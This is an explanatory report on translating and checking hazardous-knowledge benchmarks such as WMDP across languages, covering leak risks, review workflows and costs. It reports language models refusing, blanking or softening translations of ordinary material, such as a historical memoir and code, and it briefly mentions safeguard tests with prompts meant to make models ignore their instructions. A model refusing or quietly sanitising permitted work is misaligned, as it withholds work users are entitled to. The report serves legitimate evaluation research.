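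According to the brief, tests of CBRN and advanced cyber capabilities are especially concentrated in English. It gives two reasons for concern: attackers don't work only in English, and some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, so an English test may understate what a model can provide. Translating WMDP would help with the first problem but not much with the second, because its questions would still cover only what its English-speaking writers thought to ask.

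The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying solely on machine-translated English benchmarks. It warns that translated text can be unnatural, drift in meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. It prefers tests that native speakers write from scratch. Under this advice, machine translation can still provide a first draft, but someone has to check it.

That person needs to be fluent in the language and know the subject. The brief calls native fluency "necessary but not sufficient" for high-risk subjects and acknowledges that few people have both skills. A linguist and a scientist could work as a pair, but then two people would see each item instead of one.

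The brief lists translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms (websites where paid workers label data) as three more routes for leaks. Any of them may handle the text without having been vetted for sensitive material. Export controls may also limit who can see a question and in which country. Test questions may fall under the United States' International Traffic in Arms Regulations or Export Administration Regulations, or under similar rules elsewhere. The best reviewer for a Korean chemistry question may well live in South Korea, so a team should get legal advice before it recruits anyone.

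Keeping a test private also protects it from contamination, which occurs when its questions end up in a model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a translation can inherit contamination from a public English original. It recommends protecting test sets, replacing questions regularly, and publishing methods and overall results without the questions. However, outsiders can't check a private translation, so they have to trust the error rates the team reports.

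The Forum prefers measuring uplift to "static Q&A", so even a perfect translation of WMDP would not be the kind of test it most wants. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources they have. The Forum also suggests measuring what people can find by searching the web in their own language. If a Swahili speaker finds little that way, even a mediocre model could provide considerable uplift. This is a good argument for uplift studies, but they require human participants and take much longer than running a question set. A developer is unlikely to repeat one in ten languages for every new model, so multiple-choice tests are still useful for screening.

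### A joint test in ten languages

Government institutes have already organised translation and human review on a fairly large scale. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

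The prompts tested safeguards and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. None were multiple-choice. Reviewers judged whether each reply was acceptable, so the results don't measure how much the models knew about dangerous subjects.

The translators' instructions are still useful for a hazard benchmark. Translators had to leave code, commands, file names, ciphers, numerals and personal names unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless the team was sure of the official translation. Keeping terms in English prevents invented terms, but it could create a clue in a multiple-choice item, because an option left in English stands out when the other three have established Korean names. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that leaving names in English also produced mixed-language text in the translated prompts.

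The Canadian team translated 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi with Microsoft's translator inside Excel, which it chose for data security. A native speaker then checked the Farsi and corrected the Cantonese, which needed extensive changes because the software often produced Mandarin or the wrong style of Chinese characters. The prompts came from existing datasets, so a leak would have mattered little. A team translating secret items would have to find out where the software sends the text and who can read it there.

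Reviewers also found that some Cantonese prompts no longer worked because the Canadian team had translated them for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies under Canadian law. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's poems as protected by copyright, but their Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A team therefore has to choose the intended country before translating.

The project gives some idea of how reliable automatic checking is. A language model also judged the replies, and its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases, and more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The human verdicts were also imperfect. Most languages had few reviewers, and in Korea, four reviewers disagreed on several replies and one sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading. Marking a multiple-choice item is less subjective, but deciding whether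 translation has made a distractor partly true requires similar judgement.

### When a language model refuses to translate

A language model may refuse to translate a passage, return nothing, or produce a milder version. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu et al., 2024) examined translations by eight models in eight language pairs. When the models didn't give a plain translation, the most common reason was refusal. The triggers included apparently harmful content, copyrighted text, and material that isn't ordinary language, such as web addresses and code. The code trigger is relevant to WMDP because many of its cybersecurity items contain code.

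The share of text missing from translations varies widely. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate a memoir that a former Ottoman prisoner of war completed in 1724. The model's safety system blocked many sentences, giving different warnings for passages about the fighting and the love affair. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that a small Llama model refused to translate some social media posts. *MultiSlav* (2025) found far fewer gaps in a general set of sentences, and these involved subjects such as drugs, killing and explosives.

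| Source | Model | Text | Share left untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekgürler | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Memoir, from Ottoman Turkish | 23% |
| Tekgürler | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Memoir, from German | 19% |
| *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* | Llama 3.1 8B | Social media posts | Up to 8% |
| *MultiSlav* | GPT-3.5 | General sentences | 0.55% |
| *MultiSlav* | PaLM 2 | General sentences | 0.12% |

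These are older models, and current ones may behave differently. Blank output also doesn't always come from a safety system. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), blanks and refusals occurred almost only with Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde and Kanuri, which suggests the models couldn't handle those languages.

A model may also translate a sentence into one language and not another. In one example from *MultiSlav*, a model translated a sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but blocked it in Czech. Briakou and colleagues saw similar inconsistency in three of eight models. A benchmark translated by such a model could lose different items in each language.

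A softened translation is harder to detect than a refusal. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate offensive posts from Singlish, a Singaporean form of English, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Reviewers found the Tamil versions often "overly sanitized", with weaker insults and politer words, even when the meaning was correct. Only two people rated the Tamil, and insults are very different from technical terms, so this is limited evidence about science questions.

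Some results are more reassuring. *R1dacted* (2025) found no sign of censorship when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 translated politically sensitive articles, although the model did censor its answers to direct questions. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that the systems it tested "reliably preserve the toxicity profile" of the original. But the paper flagged translations that had become more toxic, so it could have missed some that had become milder.

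There seems to be no published case of a model refusing to translate items from a hazard benchmark. The nearest evidence comes from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to answer 0.6% of WMDP's biology items (about eight) and 1.7% of its chemistry items (about seven). The other models tested refused none. Refusals may be similarly rare in translation, but a service with a separate content filter could block more.

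Even a small change in meaning can invalidate an item. Suppose the question is "Which of these foods is toxic to dogs?", with the options dark chocolate, buttered toast, plain rice and boiled carrot. If the translation softens "toxic" to "unhealthy", buttered toast also becomes a reasonable answer. A reviewer who sees only the translation would not notice the change.

A refusal can also end up inside an item. If it replaces a distractor, only three real options remain, and if it replaces the key, there is no correct answer. A program can easily find empty options, but it can't easily distinguish a refusal written in Tamil from an ordinary option. Automatic checkers can fail on the same passages. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), Llama 2 13B refused to rate 4.97% of translations because the originals contained swear words.

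The team should record every refusal and pass the item to a human translator whom the organisation has approved to handle sensitive material, or to a vetted in-house translation system, which keeps the text away from outside companies. It should not quietly leave out the refused items, because they are likely to be among the most sensitive. *IndicSafe* (2026), a set of safety prompts in South Asian languages, similarly required its human translators not to tone down harmful content and to flag anything they couldn't translate.

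### A workflow for translating and checking items

The following steps combine this guidance with the methods that examination boards use.

1. Sort the items by risk. Decide who may see each one and which software may process it. Published WMDP items can go to an ordinary translation service, but withheld items should stay with cleared people on secure computers.
2. Protect code, commands, gene symbols and other fixed text, and agree on a glossary.
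3. Translate the stem and all four options together, and record refusals and blank output.
4. Give the translated item, without the key or the English text, to a subject expert who is fluent in the language. The expert chooses an answer and notes any other option that could be correct.
5. Compare the translation with the English text, looking for missing words, softened terms, changes of setting and new clues to the key.
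6. Repair any faulty item and have a different expert answer it, or drop it.
7. Publish the error rates for each language.

The fourth step is the most important, and the safety-prompt projects described here have no equivalent. A reviewer who knows the key may read an ambiguous sentence in a way that fits it. The Japanese team in the joint exercise had a similar concern because its reviewers could see the automatic judge's verdict before giving their own, and it suggested hiding the verdict in future.

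An expert whose answer to a translated question differs from the key may be wrong, so the expert should next answer the English version, still without seeing the key. If the answer changes to the keyed option, the translation probably caused the mismatch. If it stays the same, the English item may have a wrong key or the expert may not know the answer, and a second expert has to decide which.

Agreement with the key doesn't prove that an item is sound either, since the expert may have guessed or followed a grammatical clue. The comparison in step five can catch some of these cases. It can also show that translation has made an item much easier or harder to read, which a specialist who already knows the answer may not notice.

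If the team drops an item in one language, it should leave that item out of the English score as well, or the two scores will cover different questions. This becomes expensive when a comparison covers many languages. If each of ten translations loses a different random 2% of the 1,273 biology items, the number that survive in all ten is about

$$1273 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 1040.$$

Repairing an item is therefore usually better than dropping it. If the team must drop some items, it can compare each language separately with English, which loses only about 25 items per comparison.

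A team should publish error rates separately for each language, along with the number of items checked, the number with an invalid key before repair, the number dropped, and how often experts disagreed. It can publish all of this even when the items are secret. A single average across languages could hide a serious problem in one of them. For example, rates of 1% in German and 9% in Swahili would average to 5%.

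### The cost of checking every item

No published figure seems to exist for how long an expert needs to review a translated hazard item, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose that answering an item takes five minutes and comparing it with the English takes another five. Suppose also that one item in ten raises a problem that takes a further 20 minutes to resolve. For the 1,273 biology items in ten languages, the total in hours is

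$$\frac{1273 \times 10 \times 10}{60} + \frac{1273 \times 10 \times 0.1 \times 20}{60} \approx 2122 + 424 = 2546.$$

That is about 255 hours per language, or a little over six weeks of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, the ten languages would cost about $255,000, compared with a known minimum of $200,000 for the whole English set. Checking all 3,668 WMDP items would take about 7,300 hours. These totals would double if each step took twice as long, as it might for items that contain code.

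A cheaper plan is to check a random sample. If the team reviews 300 biology items in each language and finds that 5% have invalid keys, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{300}} \approx 0.025,$$

or about 2.5 percentage points either way. The true rate is then probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. (The margin is really slightly smaller, about 2.2 points, because 300 is nearly a quarter of all the biology items.)

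| Plan | Items checked per language | Hours for ten languages | Invalid items left per language, if 5% are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every biology item | 1,273 | 2,546 | Those the reviewers miss |
| Check a random sample | 300 | 600 | About 49, plus those the reviewers miss |

The sample takes less than a quarter of the time, and it may be enough for estimating an average score. For a model that gets 80% of sound items right and guesses on invalid ones, an error rate between 2.5% and 7.5% would lower the score by roughly 1.4 to 4.1 points. The evaluator could report that range beside the result. But faulty items among the 973 that nobody reviewed would remain unidentified, which is a serious weakness if a decision depends on a few difficult or high-risk questions. The team should check all the difficult and high-risk questions, but leave them out of the random sample's error rate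 because they are likely to have more errors than average.

Published projects often check far fewer than 300 translations per language. For *PolyGuard* (2025), a tool that screens content in 17 languages, three people rated each of 50 translated texts per language, a number limited by the budget. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had native speakers rate 50 prompts per language and also used automatic quality scores and back-translation of the models' replies. *IndicSafe* sampled 50 to 100. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a reviewer checked 100 machine-translated prompts per language, and agreement averaged about 97%.

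Samples of this size can reveal a very poor translation, but they can't establish a low error rate. Three bad items in 100 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%. With 50 items and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about six points, which is larger than the rate. These projects used open requests, so their samples may have been adequate for their purposes.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, with the most thorough testing for those that have many speakers or that likely attackers use. A translation team could divide its checking the same way. Under the assumptions above, reviewing every biology item in three languages and 300 items in each of the other seven would take about 1,180 hours, less than half the time needed to check everything.
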